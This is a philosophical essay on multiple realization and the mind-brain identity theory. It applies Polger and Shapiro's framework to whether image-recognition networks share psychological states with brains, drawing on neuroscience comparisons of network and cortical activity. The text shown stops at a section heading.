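This reply doesn't apply to today's networks, which are real, but another one does. According to Levin, Polger and Shapiro thought it begs the question to assume that a machine with a psychology like ours would have parts that differ *relevantly* from human brains. Perhaps anything with our psychology would also need the same relevant organization. It follows, as Endicott explains in *The Counter-Revolution over Multiple Realization*, that if two "brains" worked by the same mechanistic principles, one with neurons and the other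 with computer chips, they would not be a case of multiple realization, just as a steel watch and a titanium one are not.

Levin worried that this makes identity too easy to find. If an electronic circuit can be relevantly like a neural one, the similarity is so abstract that "one state with two realizers" may be a better description. Polger and Shapiro use a more specific standard for birds in *Bird Brains*. Birds have no neocortex, the layered tissue that mammals use for hearing, but Polger and Shapiro argue that they hear by the same kind of mechanism as mammals because they use similar types of neuron with nearly the same connections. This standard is hard to combine with their reply about machines. A chip can't qualify if the type of cell matters, and though it might if only the connections matter, an ordinary image network still wouldn't match the brain closely, because its signals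 run in only one direction.

Equal behavior wouldn't settle the question either, because the Basic Recipe requires the same function. Polger and Shapiro argue that many computational explanations are better understood as precise descriptions of the task or behavior that needs explaining, so running the same program on two systems may not be enough to show that they share a function. For example, "puts the names in alphabetical order" is true of both a clerk and a program, but it doesn't explain how either does it. Godman found this argument compelling. A computational description can fit many materials simply because it leaves out the material, even though the system still depends on it.

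Polger and Shapiro conceded that one computational theory, Fodor's *language of thought*, rules out mind-brain identities. It holds that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols. They considered it only one of several theories still in contention, along with connectionism, which uses artificial neural networks.

### A shared task

Behavior restriction, the claim that a brain and a network share a task but no psychological state, grows out of these points. For the person and the image network that both label pictures of cats, the reasoning goes as follows:

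1. The person and the network perform the same task about equally well.
2. Equal performance doesn't show that the same psychological process produced it.
3. A psychological kind has realizers in both systems only if both systems belong to that kind.
4. So, without further evidence, the task is the only thing we know to have two realizers.

This supports only a cautious version of the restriction, according to which nobody yet has good reason to say that the network shares the person's psychological state. Showing that they do not share it would require evidence that their processes differ. Baysan, in *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, notes that Polger and Shapiro themselves reject the general principle that absence of evidence is evidence of absence.

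The phrase "recognizes cats" is ambiguous. As the name of a task, it applies to anything that labels enough cat pictures correctly. As the name of a psychological process, it applies only to things that arrive at the label in a certain way. Suppose the person and the network each label 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly. The four conditions then give different results for the two meanings:

| Condition | Recognition as a task | Recognition as a psychological process |
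|---|---|---|
| Sameness | Met: both label 950 pictures correctly | Open: equal scores don't show that the process is the same |
| Difference | Met: neurons with feedback and a single pass of arithmetic on a chip are different mechanisms | Depends on grain: not met if a series of stages is all that matters |
| Relevance | Met: each system gets to the label by its own mechanism | Met only if the differing features help to explain why both processes count as recognition |
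| More than individual variation | Met: the mechanisms differ although the scores don't | Not met if the differences merely make one system somewhat faster or more accurate |

As a task, cat recognition has two realizers. The long list of labeled photographs would be a third if it included these pictures. An identity theorist can accept this, just as they can accept that there are many ways to tell the time, because a task isn't a mental state.

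If recognition is taken as a psychological process, scores alone don't show that the first condition is met. Even with better evidence, an identity theorist could describe both mechanisms as stages that build up a pattern, so that one psychological kind would still match one physical kind. The relevance condition could also fail. If people need feedback to recognize the cat behind the curtain, and the network can't recognize it at all, feedback helps explain why the two systems do different things, rather than showing that they do the same thing in different ways. Polger and Shapiro call such cases "differently different".

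Godman noticed that the test fits artifacts better than natural systems, and wondered whether this was a weakness. With networks, this creates a particular risk of confusing the task with a psychological process. Engineers build a network for a task, so a description of the task is always available, and it often uses the same words as a description of a psychological process.

### A modest identity theory

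Polger and Shapiro's modest identity theory holds that the best overall model of psychology and neuroscience makes substantial and important use of identities. Unlike the theory Putnam attacked, it doesn't cover every psychological state. In *On Multiple Realization*, on the Blog of the APA, they say they expect some psychological kinds to be neural kinds and others to have several realizers. A psychological kind could also be identical to a neural kind that has several molecular realizers.

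Polger and Shapiro expect many identities partly because they think a complex function can be performed in only a few ways. Ned Block had called a version of this idea the Disney Principle. Teacups can talk in cartoons, but the laws of nature limit what can talk in reality. Another reason is that psychology and neuroscience develop together, each influencing how the other classifies things.

Such a theory can easily allow an artificial exception. Suppose researchers established that an image network recognizes cats by the same psychological process as people, but through a relevantly different mechanism. Cat recognition would then be an exception, while pain and fear could still be brain states. Lewis and Kim would have kept a separate identity for each type of system.

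But there can't be too many exceptions, because Polger and Shapiro claim, in a line Endicott quotes, that identities are "closer to the rule than the exception". An artificial system that shared most of human psychology through different mechanisms would create hundreds of exceptions at once, which would be hard to reconcile with that claim. The Disney Principle makes such a system less likely. If a function is so demanding that there are only a few ways to perform it, a network that performs it may do so in the same way as the brain.

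### What the critics said

Baysan accused Polger and Shapiro of changing the rules by treating functionalism as a claim about all psychological kinds and the identity theory as a claim about some, which makes functionalism much easier to refute. He also said they ignored realizers that could exist only if the laws of nature were different, although many philosophers care about these. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends them against the first charge because "substantial and important use" of identities requires more than a few examples. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how many are enough. On the second charge, Polger and Shapiro maintained in 2018 that claims about what is possible also need evidence. This dispute matters little for networks, because they obey the same laws of nature as brains.

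Endicott was puzzled that a book defending mind-brain identities hardly proposes any. He expected specific claims, such as that sharp pain is the activation of delta fibers, a type of nerve fiber. He conceded that finding identities is a job for scientists and that functionalists owe specific examples too. But we can't check whether a network has the brain state that is cat recognition until someone identifies that state.

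Danny Booth (2018), as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia, saw little difference between the modest theory and functionalism. Polger and Shapiro defend psychology as a science in its own right on the grounds that psychologists can change what an organism does by intervening on its mental states. Functionalists can use the same defense. Booth also observed that researchers sometimes define a mental kind purely by behavior so they can measure it in the laboratory.

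That observation raises a difficulty for the behavior restriction. If psychologists define recognition as choosing the right label, a network that chooses the right label already meets the first condition. A defender of the restriction can reply that a way of measuring something need not be an account of what it is. A doctor may use a fever to detect an infection without thinking that the fever is the infection.

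Mark Couch also worried about deferring to scientists' classifications, because scientists in the same field often disagree. He found two standards in the book for whether a difference is relevant. One is whether the science that studies the mechanisms treats it as relevant, and the other is whether it helps to explain how something performs its function. Polger and Shapiro answered that scientists' classifications are evidence of real distinctions and, like all evidence, can be mistaken. This is reasonable for an established field. But engineers often classify networks by architecture or training method, which may have little to do with psychology, so the explanatory standard is more useful for networks.

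Mazviita Chirimuuta made the opposite complaint, that Polger and Shapiro paid too little attention to how scientists think about functions and relied too heavily on toy examples like corkscrews. Her own examples came from biology, where scientists ask what a trait is for, work backward from a function to the parts that perform it, and study how living things keep a function going when their parts change. She suspected that the fourth condition would exclude many cases in which a function survives such changes. Polger and Shapiro did not object to thinking about functions as a method, but they denied that a system must be multiply realizable just because scientists can model it that way. If function means biological purpose, as in Chirimuuta's first example, a network may be even less likely to share a function with us, because human vision evolved to help our ancestors survive, whereas engineers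 train an image network to produce labels.

Others accepted the test but thought more cases pass it. Besides the ferrets, Fang proposed examples involving enzymes and respiration. Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, agreed with Polger and Shapiro about the ferrets but not about owl monkeys. Researchers had cut the nerve to the palm side of a monkey's thumb and index finger. About a month later, the area of cortex that had responded to touch on that side responded to touch on the backs of the two fingers instead. Polger and Shapiro concluded that the area had changed its function, so the case failed the first condition. Mallatt and Feinberg replied that sensing touch on the backs of the fingers was the same function as before, now carried out by an additional area. They are right about the function, but the additional area is a nearby patch of the same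 type of cortex, so it seems to be a second copy of the same kind of realizer, like a second kidney.

Mallatt and Feinberg have a better case with birds. They accept that birds and mammals share a basic circuit of three types of neuron, but lampreys also have this circuit and lack the higher mental abilities. The more detailed wiring differs between birds and mammals. For example, birds have more feedback within the circuit, and some of their input neurons connect directly to a region involved in preparing movements. If the higher abilities depend on such details, birds and mammals may produce them through relevantly different mechanisms.

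Mallatt and Feinberg also defend Aizawa's idea that one physical difference can compensate for another. Aizawa's example was electrical wires: a thinner wire can have the same resistance as a thicker one if it is shorter. Polger and Shapiro had dismissed this example because they thought both wires resist current in the same way. The same could be said of two network units that reach the same sum with different inputs and weights. Mallatt and Feinberg offer an example that is harder to dismiss, the nerve fibers that carry an escape signal in squid and fish. The squid's fiber is fast because it is 1 to 1.5 millimeters thick. The fish's fiber is less than a tenth of a millimeter thick and is fast mainly because it is coated in insulating myelin. These look like two mechanisms for one function, although fast signaling isn't a mental state.

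Mallatt and Feinberg conclude that each mental state has only a few realizers, but often more than one. They suspect that their disagreement with Polger and Shapiro may be merely verbal, because both sides expect different brains to work in very similar ways. On their reading of the book, Polger and Shapiro treat "very similar" as "identical", whereas Mallatt and Feinberg do not. If a network shared a psychological process with us and had a mechanism very similar to the brain's, Polger and Shapiro could say that the two mechanisms belong to one physical kind, while Mallatt and Feinberg would count two realizers.

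### Evidence beyond the score

For pain, there may be no good way to show that a network shares more than a task with us. Some researchers say that fish can't feel pain because they have no neocortex, and others reply that pain may have a different realizer in fish. In *Fish and Microchips*, Michel argues that nobody can separate plausible from implausible realizers of pain without arguing in a circle. To find out whether pain requires a neocortex, for example, we would look for animals that feel pain without one, but to know that those animals feel pain, we would already have to know that it doesn't require a neocortex.

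Cat recognition is more manageable, because psychologists can often tell whether two people reached the same answer by the same process. Suppose two pupils both say that 12 times 15 is 180, but one remembered the answer and the other worked it out. Their teacher could find this out by timing them or by giving them less familiar numbers. Researchers can ask similar questions about a network:

- Do the same pictures mislead the person and the network? If each makes 50 mistakes, they may have all 50 in common or none.
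- Does their performance decline in the same way when the pictures get darker or something hides part of the cat?
- Do they go through similar intermediate steps, and does disturbing a given step have similar effects in both?
- Does the state contribute to other abilities, such as learning to recognize a new breed from one picture?

The first two questions still concern behavior, but their answers are better evidence about the process than a total score is. If the processes had nothing in common, it would be surprising for their mistakes to match across thousands of new pictures. But engineers could train a network to copy human mistakes, so evidence about the intermediate steps should count for more.

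If such evidence were strong enough, the restriction would no longer apply to that ability, though it could still apply to others. The identity theorist would then have to decide whether the two mechanisms belong to one physical kind at the relevant grain. If they do, recognizing cats can still be a single physical state in both brains and networks. If they don't, recognizing cats may be one of the exceptions that the modest theory allows. Either way, the network recognizes cats in the psychological sense.

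## Vision networks and the attribution of perception (2014 onward)

Researchers have compared networks with brains more closely in vision than in any other ability. Besides comparing their answers, they have recorded activity in the visual areas of monkeys and people and compared it layer by layer with the activity of networks given the same pictures. Recognizing a cat is therefore the best candidate for a coarse-grained functional kind.

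### Predicting neurons from a network

The founding comparison comes from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from two macaques at 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, near the end of the "what" pathway, and 128 sites in V4, which supplies much of IT's input. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables, each for a tenth of a second. The objects varied in position, size and angle, and appeared on unrelated backgrounds so that the background was no clue to the object's identity.

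The researchers first tried nearly 6,000 small network designs. The better a design sorted the objects, the better its activity tended to predict activity in IT. The correlation was 0.55 among designs chosen at random and 0.78 among designs selected for sorting well. They then built a larger network with four layers and chose its settings using pictures of other objects. It sorted the test objects about as well as people do.

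To compare this network with the monkeys, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the units in one layer to the responses at each recording site, then tested it on new images. These weights were the only numbers they fitted to the monkeys' brains. The network's top layer accounted for 48.5% of the variation in IT responses that wasn't noise, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer below it best matched V4, at 51.7%.

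The researchers also tested a control that matters a great deal for the behavior restriction, a hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels. Like the long list of labeled photographs, this model always has the right answer. But it predicted responses in IT less well than the network did, and it predicted almost nothing in V4. So the network resembled the monkeys in more than giving correct answers.

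About half the variation remained unexplained, though, and the link between performance and prediction hasn't lasted. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 research in which it no longer held. They think recent networks may be getting better at their tasks by methods that brains don't use.

### Filtering, thresholding and pooling

"A pattern built up in stages" is too vague to be a useful kind. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner described something more specific that visual cortex may share with convolutional networks, the type used in the 2014 study. Each stage of such a network carries out three operations:

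1. *Filtering:* a unit computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the input, which is high if the patch contains a certain feature. The network repeats this with the same weights at every position.
2. *Thresholding:* the unit passes on its result only if it is high enough.
3. *Pooling:* another unit takes the highest result from several neighboring positions.

This example uses a row of five pixels, where 0 is black and higher numbers are brighter. The filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. Thresholding then subtracts 2 from each result and replaces negative numbers with zero.

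| Row of pixels | After filtering | After thresholding | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark to bright: 0 0 9 9 9 | 0 9 0 0 | 0 7 0 0 | 7 |
| The same edge, one pixel to the right: 0 0 0 9 9 | 0 0 9 0 | 0 0 7 0 | 7 |
| A faint edge: 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Bright to dark: 9 9 0 0 0 | 0 −9 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The pooled result is the same for the first two rows, so it tells the next stage that this type of edge is present but not exactly where. The next stage can combine edges into corners in the same way, and later stages can combine corners into shapes. Each stage tolerates more variation in things like position and angle, which make two pictures of a cat look different. Buckner used this to explain how a mind could get the general idea of a chair from particular chairs, a problem he traced back to John Locke.

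In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported two types of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells responded to an edge in one position, and complex cells responded to it across a range of positions. In 1979, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with two types of unit modeled on these cells, and today's convolutional networks descend from that design.

Buckner acknowledged that the match is imperfect in two ways. Later research found that simple and complex cells don't fall into two groups by their wiring, as the filtering and pooling units of a network do. Networks also confidently mislabel adversarial images, which contain a little added noise that people barely notice. Buckner answered both points by choosing a coarser grain of description. He borrowed the term "generic mechanism" from the philosopher Catherine Stinson for principles of processing that different systems can share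 without having the same wiring. His explanation covers how mammals tell categories apart in natural scenes and leaves out unnatural images.

His answer about wiring is convincing, because cells can pool signals without being wired as Hubel and Wiesel expected. His answer about adversarial images is weaker, since he excludes a type of image on which the match had already failed.

Identity theorists can use Buckner's proposal as a more specific version of the stages description and answer McGrath and Russin's objection in the same way, though Buckner wasn't defending their theory.

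### How closely a network has to match

A generic mechanism leaves open how similar two systems have to be. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins started from the fact that no two brains are the same. A neuron in one monkey usually has no exact counterpart in another, so a standard that required networks to match a brain neuron for neuron would exclude other monkeys too. They proposed two requirements for a network that is meant to describe the brain's mechanism:

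- It has to run. Given new pictures, it must produce the behavior that researchers want to explain.
- Researchers have to be able to map it onto a brain with the same type of formula that they need to map one brain onto another.

For the higher visual areas, Cao and Yamins provisionally chose the type of formula used in 2014. If m1, m2 and so on are the responses of neurons in one animal, the response n of a neuron in the same area of another animal is roughly

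n = a1m1 + a2m2 + …,

where the a's are fixed weights. To map a network onto a brain, researchers put the network's units in place of the first animal's neurons. Exchanging units 12 and 40 then makes no difference, because their weights simply change places too.

A formula like this is flexible, but it can't turn every set of responses into every other. V4 in one monkey is much closer to V4 in another monkey than to IT in the same monkey. The requirement also excludes a network that does the whole task in one enormous layer, because mapping it onto a brain would take a far more complicated formula.

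Cao and Yamins used the same comparison between animals to set the tolerance, so a network needs to predict an animal's responses only as well as another animal does. They cited an unpublished correlation of about 0.8 between monkeys' IT responses, and about 0.7 between a network's and a monkey's. They said the network reached 0.93 of that standard, but 0.7 divided by 0.8 is only about 0.88. They agreed that the shortfall was serious and expected better models to need feedback.

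Researchers also reported that the filters networks learn in their early layers resemble the edge detectors of V1, although nobody designed them to. This similarity is better evidence of convergence than the stages themselves.

Cao and Yamins don't discuss Polger and Shapiro's Official Recipe, but their tolerance suggests a way to apply its fourth condition, the one about individual variation. The following argument is an inference from combining the two:

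1. Psychologists count people as recognizing cats in the same sense even though their visual areas respond somewhat differently.
2. So differences of that sort and size don't divide the psychological kind.
3. If a network differs from a brain only in that way, the difference is no more than individual variation.
4. In that case the brain and the network are not two realizers of recognition, and an identity theorist can put them in one physical kind.

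The third step requires both the sort and the size of the difference to be right, and a prediction score measures only its size.

### Two networks and a tolerance

Suppose one brain predicts another with an average correlation of 0.80, and individual pairs range from 0.74 to 0.86. Network A predicts a brain at 0.78, and network B at 0.50.

By this measure, A is as good a substitute for a brain as another brain. Its score gives no reason to put its mechanism in a different kind. B is well outside the range, so individual variation can't explain why it differs from a brain.

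It doesn't follow that B is a second realizer of recognition. B may not recognize cats in the psychological sense, or the difference may be irrelevant to recognizing cats. The researchers may also have compared the brain with the wrong layer.

Nor does it follow that A works like a brain. A and the second brain could both predict a neuron well but be right about different pictures. If two predictions have correlations r1 and r2 with the same responses, their correlation with each other is at least

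r1r2 − √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²)).

With 0.80 and 0.78, this comes to about 0.25, so A's predictions could have very little in common with the other brain's, even though their scores are almost the same.

Noise in the recordings of the predicting brain can also make the standard too easy to meet, because it lowers the score between brains, while a network's activity contains no recording noise. If such noise reduced that score from 0.80 to 0.50, B would meet the standard without changing.

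### Where the comparisons stand in 2026

Researchers now call this standard the NeuroAI Turing Test, a name from *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025). Höfling and colleagues applied it to 47 vision networks, using brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. When they used weighted sums to predict brain activity, the best networks did at least as well as another person's brain in almost all of the 19 visual areas they studied. Predicting each person's activity from the average of the other nine sets a substantially higher standard, because the average contains less noise. Höfling and colleagues suggest that this standard may be more meaningful.

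They also introduced a test that measures the kind of difference as well as its size. Activity in one person's V1 predicts activity in another person's V1 well and in some other areas less well. Each area has its own pattern of such scores, which is very similar from person to person. For example, one person's V1 might predict another's V1 at 0.80, V4 at 0.50 and IT at 0.20. If a layer of network A predicted the same three areas at 0.78, 0.75 and 0.72, it would match V1 on the usual score but not on the pattern. The layer would contain information that helps predict all three areas, but it would not resemble V1 in particular.

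All the networks fell short of people on this test. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn from video without labels, had the highest scores overall but low scores for its patterns in most areas.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat the difference between networks and brains as individual variation, because people vary without losing these patterns. An identity theorist could still argue that the difference isn't relevant to recognizing cats, since many of the 19 areas deal mainly with motion or location, but they would need evidence for this claim.

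The results also complicate Buckner's proposal. Some of the best networks were transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of a picture in a single layer and don't depend on repeated pooling. If they predict brain activity as well as convolutional networks do, a high score is poor evidence for the mechanism he proposes.

### Whether similarity reveals the mechanism

Representational similarity analysis is another common way to compare brains and networks. Researchers measure how much a system's responses differ for each pair of pictures, then check whether the pairs that produce similar responses in the brain also do so in the network. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić objected that researchers can't tell from this similarity which mechanism the brain and the network share.

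Which responses count as similar depends on how researchers measure closeness. Suppose two neurons respond to a tabby with strengths 1 and 3, to a Siamese cat with 3 and 9, and to a teapot with 3 and 1. Correlation ignores the overall strength of a response. The second neuron responds three times as strongly as the first to both cats, so the two cats match perfectly and the teapot is their opposite. But by straight-line distance, the tabby is closer to the teapot (2.8) than to the Siamese (6.3).

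The appropriate similarity measure depends on whether later parts of the brain respond to the overall strength of activity or only to its pattern. Grujičić complained that researchers choose a measure without establishing which is true, although each choice implies a different mechanism. In a study of a brain area that responds to faces, correlation favored the hypothesis that each neuron prefers one view of a face. Straight-line distance couldn't distinguish this from the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views.

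She also argued that two systems can represent different things even when the similarities among their responses are the same. People rely on shape to recognize objects, while networks often rely on texture. Cats resemble one another in both, so a system that tracks fur and one that tracks outlines may group the same pictures together.

Grujičić concluded that these networks don't explain object recognition, or even show how it could work, because they don't narrow down how the brain might encode objects. The second claim goes too far, because a network with stages does show one way simple operations can add up to recognition, even if it may not show how cells encode a cat. But her main objection is sound, and the 2026 results illustrate it. The best networks reached the level of another brain when the researchers used weighted sums, but showed no similar sign of this under similarity analysis.

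One reply is that Cao and Yamins rely on weighted sums, which Grujičić mentions but doesn't analyze. Using weighted sums avoids the problem in her example about measures of closeness, but not the one she raises about shape and texture. Units that respond to fur can predict neurons that respond to outlines as long as the fur and outlines appear together in the test pictures. Researchers would have to use pictures that separate the two, such as a cat's outline filled in with orange peel.

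Another reply is that the choice of measure need not be arbitrary. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, look for the strictest type of formula that still maps one brain onto another as accurately as possible. They tried several types on simulated networks, 31 mice and a set of human brain scans. Matching units individually was too strict to predict other brains well, and it was also worse at telling one visual area from another. For the human scans, weighted sums did best on both counts.

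They also recommend mapping in both directions, since any brain can be used to predict any other. If a brain predicted network A at only 0.40, A would contain a lot that brains lack, even though A predicted the brain at 0.78. In one comparison, several networks predicted the human brain about equally well, but the brain predicted some of them much better than others.

This largely answers the charge that weighted sums are too loose to distinguish anything. It doesn't fully answer Grujičić's objection, because telling V1 from V4 is easier than telling apart two mechanisms that could both perform V4's function.

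In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner defend networks more generally, arguing that even a network whose workings are hard to understand can help scientists understand the brain when combined with other evidence. That is a good reason to keep using networks, but usefulness is no better evidence of a shared kind here than it was in Bechtel and Mundale's argument.

The best reply would be an experiment that alters corresponding patterns in a brain and a network. If both then made the same mistakes, the similarity would be more than a correlation. Grujičić herself says that altering the activity of neurons would be the best test of which features matter.

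### "The network sees a cat"

Suppose "sees" means perceptual classification, which is sorting things by how they look. The four answers then give these verdicts on networks A and B, assuming that both label pictures of cats correctly:

| Answer | Does A (0.78) see a cat? | Does B (0.50) see a cat? |
|---|---|---|
| Local reduction | Yes, if one of its states has the role of seeing a cat | Yes, on the same condition |
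| Coarse-grained kind | Yes, if it also differs from brains in the same way that brains differ from each other | Only if a coarser description, such as Buckner's, is enough |
| Kind splitting | In a qualified sense, if few findings about human vision hold for it | In a qualified sense, on the same condition |
| Behavior restriction | Not on the evidence of its labels | Not on the evidence of its labels |

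Under local reduction, whether a network sees doesn't depend on how it compares with brains, because Lewis and Kim never required its state to resemble ours. The comparisons help more with the worry that every training run needs its own identity claim. Thobani and colleagues trained copies of one network from different random starts. At every layer, weighted sums could map one copy's activity closely onto another's when that activity was measured before each unit applied its fixed rule for turning a sum into an activation. So a single description of the state may cover all these runs.

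Theorists who define kinds coarsely have the most to gain from the comparisons. At Buckner's level of detail, they can say that an ordinary convolutional network sees a cat in the same sense as a person does. If they adopt the stricter standard that a network must match a brain as closely as another brain does, the 2026 results count against them for now.

Theorists who would treat human and network vision as separate kinds can point to adversarial images and to networks' reliance on texture, where findings about human vision do not carry over to networks. But other findings do. Early layers resemble early visual areas, later layers resemble later ones, and networks make many of the same mistakes as people. Separating the two kinds completely therefore looks premature, although "network vision" may be a useful term for anyone who needs to predict a network's mistakes.

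The behavior restriction is harder to maintain for vision than for most abilities. Its cautious version is that nobody has evidence that networks and brains share anything beyond the task, but the control with perfect labels is such evidence. A defender can still reply that the evidence is correlational, and that a network could share some visual processing with the brain without sharing the psychological state of seeing a cat.

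### Conscious seeing

People also use "see" for conscious seeing, in which the cat looks some way to the person who sees it. The comparisons don't show whether a network sees in this sense. In the 2014 study, the monkeys kept their eyes on one spot while the researchers recorded how fast the monkeys' neurons fired between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared. The researchers didn't measure what, if anything, the monkeys experienced. Buckner assumes that people can't introspect the processing he describes, so a network could share all of it and we still wouldn't know whether the network sees consciously.

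Neither a perfect score nor a low one would show whether a network has experience. To find out which physical features conscious seeing requires, researchers would first have to know which systems see consciously. Michel found the same circularity in research on pain.

An identity theorist can therefore give different answers for the two senses of "see". Place, who proposed the identity for sensations and mental images, could have agreed that a network classifies cats by the same kind of process as a person and still held that the person's experience of the cat is a brain process the network lacks.

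## Which physical state a network state is, and whether shared computation settles its kind (2022–2026)

A network's activations are numbers, and the chip that runs the network contains only electrical states that stand for them. Researchers who compare brains and networks treat activations as if they were measurements, like the firing rates of neurons. An identity theorist who wants to put a brain and a network in one physical kind therefore has to say which physical state the network's state is.

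### One number, many voltages

Suppose one unit in the image network has an activation of 5.32. A digital chip stores this as a row of binary digits, each of which is a high or low voltage. A common 16-digit format cannot represent 5.32 exactly, so the chip stores the nearest number it can, 5.3203125, as 0100010101010010. To save memory and energy, engineers often convert a trained network to an 8-digit format. The chip then stores a whole number and multiplies it by a fixed scale. With a scale of 0.05, it stores 106, or 01101010, which stands for 5.3.

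So one activation can be stored as different voltages. A given set of voltages can also represent different activations, depending on the layer's scale. If the engineers choose a scale of 0.1 for the next layer, 01101010 stands for 10.6 there.

Two chips can even compute slightly different values for the activation itself. In the 16-bit format, the next number after 2048 is 2050. A chip that adds 1 to 2048, then another 1, rounds back to 2048 both times. A chip that adds the two 1s first gets 2050. When engineers say a network is in the same state on both chips, they already mean that the states match within some tolerance.

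A unit also has no fixed physical location. The same circuits calculate unit 12's activation, then unit 40's, and then may calculate an activation for another person's photograph. Large language models run on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), and Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that these often interweave the computations for many different chats. A person's next message may go to a different machine. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware.

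An activation pattern is therefore an abstract description of many different electrical states before anyone compares it with a brain.

### Voltages, organization or function

Let N again be the network state that raises the "cat" score. An identity theorist could say that N is a pattern of voltages in one type of chip. Such a pattern is certainly physical, but local reduction would then need more identities. Three trained networks, each run on two types of chip in two number formats, would need 12 identities instead of three. The 12 states would have nearly the same effects on the labels, so psychologists would learn nothing by separating them.

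N could instead be a causal organization. On this view, a machine is in N when its stored values depend on earlier values, and affect later ones, in a certain pattern. Engineers can check for this pattern on any chip by overwriting a stored value and seeing how the cat score changes.

A running machine has more than one causal organization, though. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, gives the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as an example. In the algorithm, the representation of each piece of text depends on all the others. On a GPU, data flow one way, in sequence, through hardware that all the steps share, so the physical run and the algorithm have different causal structures.

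*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) distinguishes implementing an algorithm within an architecture from implementing an architecture in some material. One architecture can also implement another in the same piece of hardware. The image network's layers run this way on the chip's own arrangement of processor and memory, and both are real organizations of one machine. Since overwriting an activation has much the same effect on every chip, the layers are the better place to look for what explains recognition. Engineers can also make the two organizations more alike. *Duplicating the Brain* describes neuromorphic chips, which have physical "neurons" and "synapses". Mahowald and Douglas presented an early example in 1991, an analog circuit that behaved in some ways like a biological neuron.

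The remaining candidate is the mathematical function, the rule that assigns a set of scores to every possible picture. A network can compute a function but can't be in one, because a function has no location and no effects. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that people who identify the mind with computation may mean either what a system computes or the algorithm it uses. Two systems can compute the same function with different algorithms, just as two pupils can multiply 12 by 15 in different ways and both get 180.

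In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that a system's cognitive properties depend only on how the states of its output surface depend on those of its input surface, so its algorithm doesn't matter. He imagines a computer that replaces someone's brain and consults an enormous set of spreadsheets. Each row pairs a possible state of the senses with a response and the number of the next sheet to open. On his view, if the spreadsheets produced the right responses, the computer would believe whatever the person believed.

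The long list of labeled photographs is similar to this machine but smaller, and even it is too large to exist. A photograph of 150,528 color values, with 256 possible levels each, can take more than 10^362,000 forms, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. The example therefore shows at most what we would say about an impossible machine.

The choice of candidate affects all four answers:

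| Answer | N is a pattern of voltages | N is a causal organization | N is a mathematical function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reduction | One identity per chip type and number format | One identity per trained set of weights, or fewer | No identity, because a function isn't a physical state |
| Coarse-grained kind | Excludes brains, and even the same network on another chip | Can include both brains and networks | Includes whatever computes the function, but isn't a physical kind |
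| Kind splitting | Splits a single network's states from chip to chip | Splits if few findings about people hold for the network | Gives no reason to split systems that compute the same thing |
| Behavior restriction | Applies even to one network on two chips | Open to testing, by altering activations | Leaves only a shared task, unless the function includes the intermediate steps |

Causal organization is the only candidate under which evidence could favor any of the four answers, but an argument by Worden (2025) raises doubt about whether it is in the machine. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* argues that the information needed to read volts as bits is not inside a computer, and concludes that no computer can be conscious. The 8-digit format shows that some of the decoding is inside, because the machine applies the scale when it passes a value on. Whether 01101010 stands for 5.3 or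 10.6 therefore makes a physical difference. The machine may not, however, contain anything that makes the "cat" score about cats. Whatever does so matters for meaning, and perhaps for consciousness, but an identity theorist can describe N's organization without it.

### Why computing doesn't guarantee many realizers

Functionalists have a shortcut past all this. If thinking is computing, and a computation can run on anything, then a brain and a network that run the same computation share a mental state in different materials. In their 2023 article, Polger and Shapiro tried to block the shortcut. Their argument concerns cognition and goes roughly as follows:

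1. Brains have the features of computers only if thinking literally is computing.
2. Scientists' success in describing brains as computing doesn't show that it is. One can also describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, but a stomach isn't a computer.
3. Suppose thinking is computing all the same. Calling a computation "abstract" can mean that it is a mathematical object, or that it is a physical process described with some details left out.
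4. If it is a mathematical object, many realizers are easy to find, because nearly anything can stand for it under some description.
5. If it is a physical process, leaving out details doesn't give it more realizers. Water is still only H2O when someone calls it "the stuff that fills the oceans".
6. Computing in a brain is a physical process. So even if thinking is computing, it may have only one kind of realizer.

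To support the second step, they cite Mazviita Chirimuuta's account of models in neuroscience. A model may show that a group of neurons behaves as it does because this behavior encodes signals efficiently. Such a model explains what the behavior is good for without describing the mechanism that produces it.

An image network computes because engineers built it to. If the brain only resembles a computer, the two systems don't share a computation, and the functionalist's argument from shared computation fails. But the models Chirimuuta calls I-minimal don't show that brains *don't* compute, so a functionalist could still look for evidence about the brain's mechanism.

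The distinction between the two senses of "abstract" is more important. Alan Turing's imaginary machine had an infinite memory, which no physical machine can have. If mental states were abstract objects of that sort, the identity theory would be false because such objects aren't physical, regardless of how many realizers they had.

Polger and Shapiro also returned to Fodor's example of Gresham's law. The law originally concerned coins whose metal was supposed to be worth their face value. People spent the worn or shaved coins and saved the heavy ones, so the bad money stayed in circulation. The law covers many currencies, but it holds because of physical facts about the coins. A generalization about networks could likewise hold because of physical facts about the chips. If networks in the 8-digit format confuse similar breeds of cat more often, they do so because of how the chip rounds.

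### Medium independence

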